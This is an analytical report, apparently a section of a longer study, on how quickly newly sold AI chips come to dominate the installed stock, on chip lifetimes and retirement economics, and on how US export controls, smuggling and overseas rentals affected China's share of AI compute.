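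Errors in the sales estimates are unlikely to overturn the result. New chips would make up less than half of the stock only if Epoch AI had overestimated sales in the last four quarters by a factor of more than 2.3, well above its usual margin of 1.5, while getting earlier sales right. Using Huang's figures would raise the new share from 70% to between 71% and 73%.

New chips should make up a smaller share of the stock the next year. If sales over the twelve months to September 2026 were 2.5 times those of the year before, makers sold another 28.9 million H100e and the stock reached 45.4 million. New chips would then be 64% of the stock, close to the 62% implied by the estimate that capacity grew by a factor of 2.6.

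The older Nvidia series covers more years. In it, chips added during the year made up about 60% of the total at the end of 2020, 59% in 2021, 61% in 2022, 40% in 2023 and 64% in 2024. The 2023 figure is oddly low, since sales were surging that year. This is likely because Epoch AI inferred the mix of chips in that series from the dates when known data centres began operating, and H100s sold in 2023 may have shown up there late. Adding the newer sales estimates to the stock at the end of 2021 gives growth by a factor of 1.8 in 2022 and 2.8 in 2023, compared with 2.6 and 1.7 in the older series. Over the two years together, the results are closer, at 5.1 and 4.3. The share of new chips is therefore less certain after one year than after two, when it is about 80% by either method.

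### Counting chips instead of computing power

The stock looks much older when measured by the number of chips. The five designers sold about 19.3 million chips between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 53% were sold in the last four quarters, and the other 9.2 million were sold earlier.

The difference arises because most of the recent growth came from faster chips. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the computing power sold rose by a factor of 2.9, while the number of chips sold rose by a factor of only 1.2. Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips than a year earlier, but they had almost three times the computing power.

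The 70% is the relevant figure for the balance of computing power between countries. But to register or inspect every chip, a regulator has to find the 9.2 million, however slow each one is. As chips get faster, limiting the number sold also becomes a poor way to limit computing power.

### How quickly a generation fades

Nvidia's chip generations show the same turnover. In the third quarter of 2020, Volta, launched in 2017, provided 95% of the installed computing power from Nvidia chips. As its successor, Ampere, arrived in quantity, Volta's share fell to 74% in the fourth quarter, 50% by the middle of 2021 and 12% by the end of 2022.

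The Volta chips' combined computing power was about 10^20 operations per second at the end of 2020 and slightly more two years later. Their share of total computing power fell by a factor of six over those two years, or about 2.5 a year, which is what the formula gives for a group of chips that hardly anyone adds to. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of the Volta chips' computing power remained at the end of 2024, when it made up only 2% of the total.

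Ampere's share of the installed total also fell, from 87% at the end of 2022 to 21% at the end of 2024, while Hopper's rose from 3% in early 2023 to 77%. Blackwell's share then rose even faster. Nvidia began selling it in the last quarter of 2024, and by September 2025 it made up 54% of all the computing power Nvidia had sold since 2022. Hopper had taken about six quarters to reach half of the installed total.

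Sales of the older generation have almost ended. In the table, quarterly sales of the H100 and the closely related H200 peaked at 791,000 chips in the third quarter of 2024 and fell to 127,000 a year later. In the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $0.6 billion on them, out of roughly $60 billion for all AI chips.

Under conditional supply, a chip's generation can matter more than its sale date. If Nvidia had built a security feature into Blackwell and regulators had required nothing else, the feature would have covered 35% of the computing power in the table in September 2025. That is half of the 70% that came from chips less than a year old. The other half came from older models that Nvidia was still selling and from other designers' chips. A feature introduced with one company's next generation therefore covers the stock much more slowly than a rule that applies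 to every chip sold from a given date.

### Which suppliers a rule would have to reach

The quarterly table also gives a first estimate of the controllable share.

| Designer | H100e sold, 2022 to September 2025 | Share | Share of the last four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10.7 million | 64.5% | 62% |
| Google | 2.8 million | 16.9% | 19% |
| Amazon | 1.5 million | 9.0% | 9% |
| AMD | 1.0 million | 6.1% | 6% |
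| Huawei | 0.6 million | 3.5% | 4% |

American companies designed all but 3.5% of the computing power. If the rule of 1 October 2024 had applied only to their chips, its controllable share a year later would have been 67% instead of 70%. If it had applied only to Nvidia's chips, the share would have been 44%. Nvidia is by far the largest supplier, but a rule limited to its chips misses more than a third of new computing power, most of it in chips that Google and Amazon order for themselves. A buyer who cannot get Nvidia chips may still be able to rent Google's or Amazon's through their cloud services.

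Huawei's figure is one of the least reliable in the table, but an error in it would hardly change the result. Huawei's share would be 6.7% if it had sold twice as much as Epoch AI estimates, and is well below 3.5% if the Commerce Department's figure for 2025 is right.

The 3.5% counts chips by designer, so it includes some Huawei chips that foreign governments could have restricted through controls on factories or memory. Until the US tightened the relevant export controls, Huawei imported processor dies from TSMC, as well as high-bandwidth memory, according to You et al. They suggest that the Commerce Department's low figure may cover only chips made entirely within China.

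The table also leaves out some designers. Huawei is the only Chinese company in it, so the output of any others would add to the part that American rules don't reach. Epoch AI notes that Meta and Microsoft have their own chips but make far fewer than Google and Amazon. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun to ship OpenAI's first chip. Such projects increase the number of companies that a rule on designers has to name, but not the number of foundries.

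The shares show that Chinese firms made few of the world's AI chips. The controllable share of future chips depends on how fast Chinese output could grow, which these figures don't measure.

### What sales records cannot show

Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are running, so its count can include chips not yet in use. If chips enter use three months after sale, as assumed before, the 3.9 million H100e sold in the third quarter of 2025 would not yet have been in use at the end of September. The working stock would then have been 12.6 million H100e. Chips sold since October 2024 would have made up 61% of it, compared with 70% when the third-quarter chips are included.

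The delay varies by owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a lag between when Nvidia records a sale and when OpenAI can use the chips, because OpenAI mostly rents its computing power from cloud companies. A shortage of electricity or finished buildings would lengthen the delay for everyone, but this would not appear in the sales figures.

Designers' accounts also don't show where chips end up. Nvidia may sell to a server maker in one country, which sells to a cloud company in another, which rents the chips to a developer in a third. Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where chips go, and its *AI chips* reports that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. Epoch AI also searches for the buildings that house the chips, and by September 2026 it had located an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites, according to its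 *AI data centers*. For the rest, more than half of the stock, the best public evidence is still a sales estimate. The missing addresses are a serious problem for a regulator who wants to inspect old chips, but not for one who only needs to know how much of the total is new.

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its sales totals, so if some older chips are already out of use, the true share of new ones is higher than 70%.

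Chips in storage have the opposite effect. Revenue is the same whether the buyer installs a chip at once or keeps it in a warehouse. A company or government that expects a control has good reason to buy early. Suppose buyers had had a quarter's warning of the rule of 1 October 2024 and had brought forward all of the following quarter's purchases, about 1.9 million H100e. Total sales up to September 2025 would have been the same, but the rule would have covered 58% of them instead of 70%.

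## How long installed chips stay in use

Sales records show when chips join the stock but not when they leave it, so the retirement rate has to come from evidence about how long chips last. People mean different things by a chip's lifetime. Its failure lifetime ends when it breaks for good. Its economic lifetime ends when its work is no longer worth the power and space it uses. Its accounting lifetime is the number of years over which the owner's accounts spread its purchase price (depreciation).

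Computing power leaves the stock only when chips fail or are no longer worth running. A fully depreciated chip has no book value but works as well as it did the day before. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that Meta would probably keep using its chips for a while after writing them off. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) quotes him as adding that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier.

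### When chips fail

Reports from large training clusters describe frequent failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors) would have a failure about every 30 minutes, or some 17,500 a year. If each failure destroyed a chip, the cluster would lose 17.5% of its chips annually.

The real loss is much smaller, because these reports count anything that interrupts a job as a "failure", including software errors and bad connections. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) simulates H100 clusters using the failure rate that Meta reported for training its Llama 3 model. It assumes that 78% of failures are hardware faults, which take three or five days to recover from, and that the rest are software faults, which take three hours. Some recoveries involve replacing a chip, but the failure rate doesn't show how many.

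Repairs keep some machines out of use. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer with A100 and H100 chips, and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20% spare capacity to absorb failures. This downtime reduces the capacity of the whole stock, but it changes the balance between old and new chips only if one group fails more often. Newer chips are not necessarily more reliable. According to figures cited in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the H100 runs less than a third as long between memory errors as the older A100.

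The best long record of individual chips comes from Titan, an older supercomputer. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs, using data collected over nearly seven years. The first failure was a lost connection to the host computer in 1,127 GPUs and a double-bit memory error in 3,093. Together these make up 22% of the GPUs, or about 3.5% a year if all of them ran for the full period. The true rate could be higher because GPUs installed later ran for less time, or lower because some may have worked again after their first failure. GPUs at the top of a cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom, so the rate partly depends on the building and the cooling.

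*DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports on a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s (Volta generation) that ran continuously for a year. Restarts or similar fixes resolved 50 of its 58 incidents, and the other eight required new parts: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. So 0.8% of the GPUs were replaced that year, though with so few chips the true rate could be as high as 4%.

*Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), gives a much shorter lifetime. It relies on an unnamed Google architect who thought that GPUs under normal AI workloads last one or two years, and three at most. If that were right, hardly any A100s sold in 2022 would still work, yet cloud companies still rent them out. Analysts quoted in Fortune (2025) said that Google was running seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation.

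Failure alone would therefore retire perhaps 1 to 4% of chips a year. The estimate is less certain for the H100 and its successors, which are too new for anyone to have observed over a full lifetime.

### Depreciation periods

The largest cloud companies mostly depreciate their servers over five or six years. *The Useful Life Question* reports that Microsoft moved from four years to six in its 2023 financial year and expected the change to raise that year's operating income by about $3.7 billion.

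In January 2025 Amazon and Meta changed the period over which they depreciate servers, which affected their accounts but not the number of servers they had. Amazon shortened the period from six years to five for some of its servers and networking equipment, which added $1.4 billion to its depreciation that year, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta lengthened the period to 5.5 years for most of its servers, and Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* puts the reduction in its 2025 depreciation at $2.92 billion.

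Amazon also decided to retire some equipment early, which does affect the stock. Behind the Balance Sheet quotes Amazon attributing the decision to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and reporting a charge of about $920 million for the last quarter of 2024. The charge covered servers and networking equipment in general, so it is weak evidence about AI chips.

The changes to useful-life estimates in 2026 have less to do with chips. Calcalist reports that Meta extended its estimate for some non-AI servers to seven years. In October, Microsoft raised its estimate for offices and data-centre buildings from 15 years to 25, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*.

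Critics say the depreciation periods for AI chips are too long. The investor Michael Burry argues that the hardware's real economic life is two to three years, and he estimates that using that figure would cut the big cloud providers' reported earnings by more than $176 billion over several years. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia replied that its customers use four to six years because the chips stay in use that long. An analyst named Brightman also thinks the real lives are much shorter (Fortune, 2026). He counts an asset as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, operating expense and cost of capital.

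Brightman's test is a reasonable way to judge whether buying a chip was a good investment, but not to predict when the owner will switch it off. By then the owner has spent the purchase price, so only the running costs matter to that decision. Even if Burry and Brightman were right about the profits, the chips would still be running.

### What old chips earn

Owners stop using chips for the most demanding work long before they retire them. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, defining a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute at publication. For five designs, beginning with the V100, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Owners can then move the chips to less demanding work. One expert quoted in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) estimates that GPUs can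 be used for training for 18 to 24 months and then for inference for about five more years.

Rental prices determine whether that work is profitable. In 2024 H100 rents were falling by 40% or more a year, according to Latent Space, and many analysts expected the faster Blackwell chips to push rents down further. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argued that once Blackwell was widely available, running H100s in data centres short of power would make no sense "at any rental price".

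SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. On-demand rental capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis attributes this mainly to surging demand for AI services. Expensive memory had also raised server prices, which led some operators to delay new installations.

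Rental prices kept rising through the year. In mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The A100, by then six years old, also cost more to rent than in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that used H100s kept nearly 80% of their original value.

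Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised prices. The median for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while the median for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 over the same period. These medians are rough because the mix of listings changes from month to month.

### When an owner switches a chip off

An owner who can buy new chips freely should keep an old one as long as running it costs less than buying and running new chips that supply the same computing power.

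This calculation assumes that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and that each chip needs twice its rated power once the rest of the server, the network and the cooling are included. Zuckerberg put the cost of data-centre capacity at about $15 billion a gigawatt, or $15,000 per kilowatt. Spread over 15 years, the life Microsoft used to assume for its buildings, space costs $1,000 per kilowatt a year. Feeley interprets the $15 billion as including servers, in which case space costs less and old chips stay in use longer.

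Epoch AI's sales table lists the A100 at 400 watts. At double that, or 0.8 kilowatts, the chip uses about 7,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The electricity costs $560 and the space costs $800, so keeping the chip on costs $1,360 a year.

A new B200 is rated at 1,200 watts and costs $1,680 a year in electricity and $2,400 in space. Spreading its $37,000 price over five years adds $7,400 a year, for a total of $11,480. A B200 provides 2.53 H100-equivalents (H100e) and an A100 only 0.315, so doing the A100's work on a B200 would cost $1,430 a year. That is slightly more than the A100 costs to run, so the A100 is only just worth keeping. It would not be worth keeping if electricity cost more than about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

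| | Yearly cost of keeping it on | Same computing power on a B200 | On a chip twice as fast as a B200, at the same price and power | On a Huawei 910C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1,360 | $1,430 | $720 | $2,620 |
| H100 | $2,380 | $4,540 | $2,270 | $8,310 |

The H100 costs about half as much to keep as to replace with B200s. It would be worth switching off once a chip twice as fast as the B200 sold at the same price and used the same power. This calculation leaves out interest and the price of the new server around the chip, both of which would favour keeping the old chips.

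All this assumes that anyone can buy a B200 at the usual price, but supply was too short for that in late 2026. The B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), about seven times its hourly cost in this example. The H100 rented for $2.95 an hour and costs 27 cents an hour to keep running. At those rents, hardly any owner has a reason to switch off a working A100 or H100.

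The exception is an owner with no spare power, the case Princeton CITP had in mind. At the November rents, H100s earned $2.11 an hour per kilowatt, while B200s earned $3.61 even after deducting their purchase price. An owner who could get B200s would gain by replacing the H100s, but could then sell the H100s to someone with spare power, and they would remain in the world's stock.

### Longer use under a denial control

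Chip owners in a country under a denial control can't buy the B200 at the usual price, so they have to compare their old chips with a worse replacement. The last column of the table uses the Huawei 910C, which Epoch AI lists at $20,000, 700 watts and about 0.77 H100e. Even if Chinese owners could buy as many 910Cs as they wanted, using them to replace an A100's work would cost nearly twice as much as keeping the A100. When a faster Nvidia generation makes the H100 not worth running elsewhere, the H100 will still be well worth running in a country that can't buy the newer chips.

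There is little direct evidence of longer use. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese price report from September 2026, reports that A100 and A800 rents both rose the week before. The highest H100 rent it lists is 85,000 yuan per machine per month, in the Yangtze River Delta. At eight chips per machine and seven yuan to the dollar, that is about $2.10 per chip per hour, which is lower than the American figures. Chinese rents therefore don't show a scarcity premium, but they are far above the cost of running an H100.

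Many more of a country's original chips stay in use if owners run them until they fail. If 4% failed each year and none were retired early, 82% would be left after five years, compared with a third if owners retired 20% each year for economic reasons. A control can also make spare parts harder to get, which would raise the failure rate somewhat, though owners can take parts from broken machines.

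### Retirement rates in the formula

The table shows a range of retirement rates applied to a fast-growing stock of chips and to a constant stock, in which new chips only replace retired ones.

| Retirement rate (d) | New share after 1 year, g = 2.5 | After 2 years, g = 2.5 | Constant stock: time until half is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 61% | 85% | 23 years |
| 10% | 64% | 87% | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 68% | 90% | 3.1 years |
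| 30% | 72% | 92% | 1.9 years |

The lowest rate is close to the rate at which chips fail. The highest matches the assumption in *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (2026) that owners replace each GPU after 3.3 years, but nothing in 2026 rental prices suggests that they retire chips so quickly. At a growth factor of 2.5, the choice of rate hardly matters, and Epoch AI leaves depreciation out of its growth estimate because it considers the effects "negligible".

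If the stock of installed chips stays constant, the retirement rate determines how quickly new chips replace old ones. New chips make up half of the stock after about three years if 20% of chips are retired each year, but only after more than two decades if 3% are.

The retirement rate also depends on why growth has stopped. If demand collapses, rents fall and owners switch off their least efficient chips, which speeds up turnover. If a production cap stops growth, chips stay scarce and owners keep them. For example, a cap that allows yearly deliveries equal to 20% of the original stock would hold the stock constant if owners retired 20% of their chips each year. If they retire only 5% a year, the stock keeps growing, and new chips take more than four years, instead of three, to make up half of it.

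## What happened to China's share of AI compute after 2022

The US export controls on AI chips for China are the best available test of the formula for one country's share. If the formula holds, China's share of installed computing power should have moved towards its share of new deliveries within a year or two, and the chips it bought before the controls should soon have made little difference. Sales records roughly match this prediction. It is much less clear how far China's share fell, because official sales figures exclude the chips that Chinese companies smuggled in or rented abroad.

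### The rules and the chips they let through

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs the export controls, has both tightened and loosened them since 2022.

| Date | Change | Chips that Chinese buyers could still get officially |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts chips above set levels of arithmetic speed and link speed | Nvidia's A800 and H800 |
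| October 2023 | BIS tightens the limits, which rules out the A800 and H800 | Nvidia's H20, AMD's MI308X |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20, and sales nearly stop | Very few |
| July 2025 | The US lifts the H20 restriction, but China then restricts imports | The H20, if Beijing agrees |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider licences for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 | The H200 and AMD's MI325X, case by case |
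| November 2026 | BIS requires licences to supply data centres abroad that rent to Chinese companies | No change for chips shipped to China |

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports sales figures drawn mostly from Epoch AI's data. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s under the earlier rules, between October 2022 and October 2023. Nvidia had slowed the links between these chips but left their arithmetic speed roughly unchanged, so an H800 still counts as 1 H100e. The first year of controls therefore did little to limit the computing power China could buy.

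The H20 was far weaker, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed. Chinese customers bought nearly 1.5 million of them, over six times the number of A800s and H800s, but these came to only 224,000 H100e, compared with 155,000 for the older models. (Fast memory makes the H20 better at inference than this figure suggests.)

### China's share of new deliveries

Epoch AI's quarterly sales table lists the A800, H800 and H20 separately from the chips Nvidia sold elsewhere. Adding Huawei's chips, most of which stay in China, to these three gives an estimate of official deliveries to China.

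| Period | Nvidia chips made for China (H100e) | Huawei chips (H100e) | Share of all H100e sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 146,000 | no data | 11.3% |
| 2024 | 144,000 | 180,000 | 6.1% |
| January to September 2025 | 80,000 | 396,000 | 4.9% |

China's share of new computing power fell by more than half in two years, even though the amount it received more than tripled. Chips made for China fell from 16.7% of the computing power sold in the third quarter of 2023 to 4.3% in the fourth, when the second rule took effect. H20 deliveries peaked at 54,000 H100e in the first quarter of 2025, just before the licence requirement, and were below 3,000 two quarters later.

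The sales table has gaps before 2024. The missing Huawei sales make China's 2023 share too low, and the missing AMD and Amazon sales make it too high. If AMD and Amazon are excluded from every year, China's shares are 11.3%, 7.7% and 5.8%, so the fall is smaller but still large.

### China's share of the stock

The calculation below adds up these deliveries to estimate China's share of the stock. It also includes the 330,000 H100e of Nvidia chips installed worldwide at the end of 2021 and the roughly 198,000 A100s (62,000 H100e) that ChinaTalk estimates China bought before October 2022. It assumes that no chips were retired.

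| Date | World stock (H100e) | China's stock, official channels (H100e) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0.6 million | 71,000 | 11.6% |
| End of 2023 | 1.9 million | 217,000 | 11.4% |
| End of 2024 | 7.2 million | 541,000 | 7.5% |
| September 2025 | 16.9 million | 1.02 million | 6.0% |

China's share of AI compute hardly changed while the H800 was on sale, then fell by a third in the year after the H20 replaced it. By September 2025 the share was 6.0%. The A100s that Chinese companies owned when the controls began accounted for only 0.4 percentage points of that, because the world's stock of AI compute had grown 27-fold since the end of 2022.

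China's official stock still grew by a factor of 14, even as its share fell. The starting share is uncertain because the calculation leaves out any chips China owned from generations before the A100. Including them would make the fall in share steeper.

Other counts of China's share differ by a factor of three. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns chips to the companies that own them. A later estimate, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records to find which country the chips end up in. ChinaTalk adds up chips from every source, including those that Chinese companies rent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts only large machines that its researchers could identify.

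| Count | What it includes | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Chips that Chinese companies had acquired officially by the end of 2025 | just over 5% |
| ChinaTalk, without rented chips | Official purchases, smuggled chips and Chinese-made chips | 9% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips that ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | about 10% |
| ChinaTalk, full count | The same categories plus chips rented abroad | 14% |
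| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Performance of known AI supercomputers in China in 2025 | 15% |

The ChinaTalk percentages divide its totals by Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025.

Most of the gap between 5% and 10% probably comes from chips that the ownership count leaves out. Epoch AI's "China" category covers chips, including Huawei's, that mainland companies bought through official channels. It excludes smuggled chips, which would add about 3 percentage points on Epoch AI's median estimate, and chips from other Chinese makers. ChinaTalk's figures for nine of these makers, led by Alibaba's T-Head, add up to 204,000 H100e, or another percentage point. Adding both brings the ownership count to just over 9%.

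A customs count can include smuggled chips if Chinese importers declare them. Smuggling breaks American law, but selling the chips inside China is legal, so importers may have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI says this is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

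The 15% from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is the least reliable of these estimates of China's share, because the researchers may have found a larger fraction of the machines in one country than in the other. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. But the researchers also missed most of the machines elsewhere, so the 15% could be too high or too low.

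ChinaTalk checked its total of 2.8 million H100e (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million) by estimating how much computing power China's AI services need. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* starts with 237,000 H100e running continuously to serve users. It assumes the chips assigned to this work are busy 55% of the time, which raises the requirement to 431,000, and adds 128,000 for training. It then assumes only 20% of the country's chips are in use at any moment, which again gives 2.8 million.

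The match is less impressive than it looks, because the author considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the last step, and that range gives totals from 5.6 million (at 10%) down to 1.9 million (at 30%).

Chinese statistics are more useful for growth than for levels. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that the research company IDC and the server maker Inspur expect China's AI computing power to grow by 87.9% in 2026, to 2,576.5 exaflops. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*, which covers a computing conference in Hunan, gives almost the same level, 2,592 exaflops, for the end of September 2026, but annual growth of 146%.

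World capacity grew by a factor of about 2.6 over a similar period. China's share shrank by more than a quarter in a year if IDC's growth rate is right, but by only about 5% if the rate from Hunan is right. China's reported capacity would equal about 2.6 million H100s, or about 6% of the world's stock at the time, if the statistics count 16-bit operations.

### How many chips were smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power. The estimate combines two calculations, one based on chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains and the other on chips for sale in China.

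The first starts with a list of allegations from indictments and news investigations, which together cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost nine tenths of the computing power. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported some 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found when it inspected the company's sites.

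The researchers reduce these figures because allegations may be false or shipments may not have reached China. They then scale the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Their central assumption, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. Their median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. The researchers assume 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. They also assume that a further 18% or so of smuggled chips went directly to users. This calculation gives a median of 700,000 H100e.

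The two medians are fairly close, but this is only modest support because both ranges are wide and both calculations use some of the same cases. Two earlier estimates are also similar. CNAS put the number at 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and ChinaTalk put the total to the end of 2025 at 452,000 H100e. However, these estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI's second calculation follows the CNAS method and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure.

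A single case can also change the estimates considerably. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment, which explicitly alleges only that $510 million of servers reached China.

The trade gap with Malaysia is more independent evidence. At the ratio of price to computing power in the Supermicro case, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100e through one country, a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Other trade records show much less. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes a study by the nonprofit C4ADS that traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS counted only shipments that named the chips, so its figure is a poor guide to the total.

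China's share of new deliveries fell much less if smuggled chips are counted. The table adds Epoch AI's yearly smuggling estimates to official sales and Huawei's output. The 2025 share is based on assumed worldwide deliveries of 13.1 million H100e, which is Epoch AI's total of 20 million minus sales up to the end of 2024.

| Year | Official channels and Huawei | With median smuggling | With the 90% range for smuggling |
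|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.1% | 9.1% | 7% to 14% |
| 2025 | 4.6% | 8.3% | 6% to 14% |

If the median estimate of smuggling is right, China's share of new computing power fell from about 11% in 2023 to 8% in 2025, rather than to less than 5%. If the upper estimate is right, the share did not fall. Counting smuggled chips would also raise Epoch AI's estimate of China's share of the total stock at the end of 2025, from just over 5% to between 7 and 13%. That share was roughly 12% when the controls began.

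Smugglers also brought in better chips than China could buy legally. Epoch AI thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's latest, the B200 and B300. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service smuggled chips, so it is uncertain how many of them work in large clusters. But they resold for up to twice the manufacturer's price, which suggests that buyers found them useful.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

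Chinese companies can also use chips in data centres outside China, which US rules generally permitted until November 2026. These chips count towards the stock of the country and company that hold them, so neither the ownership count nor the customs count includes them in China's stock.

ChinaTalk's April 2026 count includes about 1.03 million rented H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Rented compute is the largest and least certain of the four categories. The others are 904,000 H100e made in China, about 460,000 bought legally and 452,000 smuggled. ChinaTalk added up reported projects, especially a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor, and then allowed for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, with the low end more likely.

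Later figures suggest that China's rented computing power has grown, but more slowly than the rest. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, which uses a new model, puts the rented share at about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026, down from over a third in April. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates China's total at 4.6 million H100e in 2026, of which about 1 million is rented, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year from 20 million, it was about 43 million by October, and China had access to about 11% of it.

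The Institute for Progress expected China's total to reach 8.8 million H100e in 2027, including 2.8 million rented by the end of the year. If the world's stock kept growing at the same pace, China's total would be about 6.5% of it.

Rented chips matter most for training, because they are newer than most chips in China and sit in larger clusters. Their distance from the user is not much of an obstacle to training, since the chips that exchange data with each other are all in the same place. ChinaTalk thought in April that long distances would make rented chips unsuitable for large training runs, but by November it estimated that rented clusters made up a third of the computing power that China could use to train its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100e. It also cites an analysis of six leading models from four Chinese developers, which found signs that the developers had used Blackwell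 chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

The rule BIS issued on 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. Existing providers have ninety days to obtain licences or face restrictions on future exports. The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts buyers based in the US if the exporter reports the shipments.

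The US government has some control over chips already installed because it can threaten to cut off a provider's supply of new ones. A data centre in Johor can't easily keep its Chinese tenants on old hardware if it would lose access to new hardware by doing so. The threat is stronger when the total stock of chips grows quickly, because a provider that can't get new chips soon loses most of its market share.

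The rule's effect depends on enforcement. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, and ByteDance, which runs a very large one, is probably the main customer at the two largest sites in Johor. It also doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that for each additional 10% of China's rented computing power the rule stops, the growth of China's frontier computing power will be delayed by just over a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, the rule would have to stop about half of the rented computing power to cause the six-month delay in the article's title.

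### How much of the fall did the controls cause?

China's share of official deliveries might have fallen without any controls. American spending on AI grew enormously after 2022, Chinese demand may have been weaker, and Chinese companies may have stockpiled chips before each new rule.

Comparing spending with computing power helps separate these explanations. If American companies had simply outspent Chinese ones, China's share of spending on Nvidia chips should have fallen about as much as its share of the computing power. The table uses Epoch AI's prices and quantities to show the A800, H800 and H20 as a share of all Nvidia AI chips sold.

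| Period | Share of spending | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| January to September 2023 | 22% | 19% |
| October to December 2023 | 6% | 5% |
| 2024 | 13% | 4% |
| January to March 2025 | 14% | 3% |
| July to September 2025 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Faster growth in spending outside China explains part of the fall in China's share. Chinese spending on Nvidia chips more than doubled, from a yearly rate of $5.2 billion before the October 2023 rule to $11.6 billion in 2024, but spending by everyone else quadrupled. If computing power had grown in proportion to spending, China's share of it would have fallen from 19% to about 12%. It fell to 4% because the H20 cost about $80,000 per H100e, compared with $30,000 for the H800. The larger part of the fall therefore came from the switch to the weaker H20, which the October 2023 rule caused.

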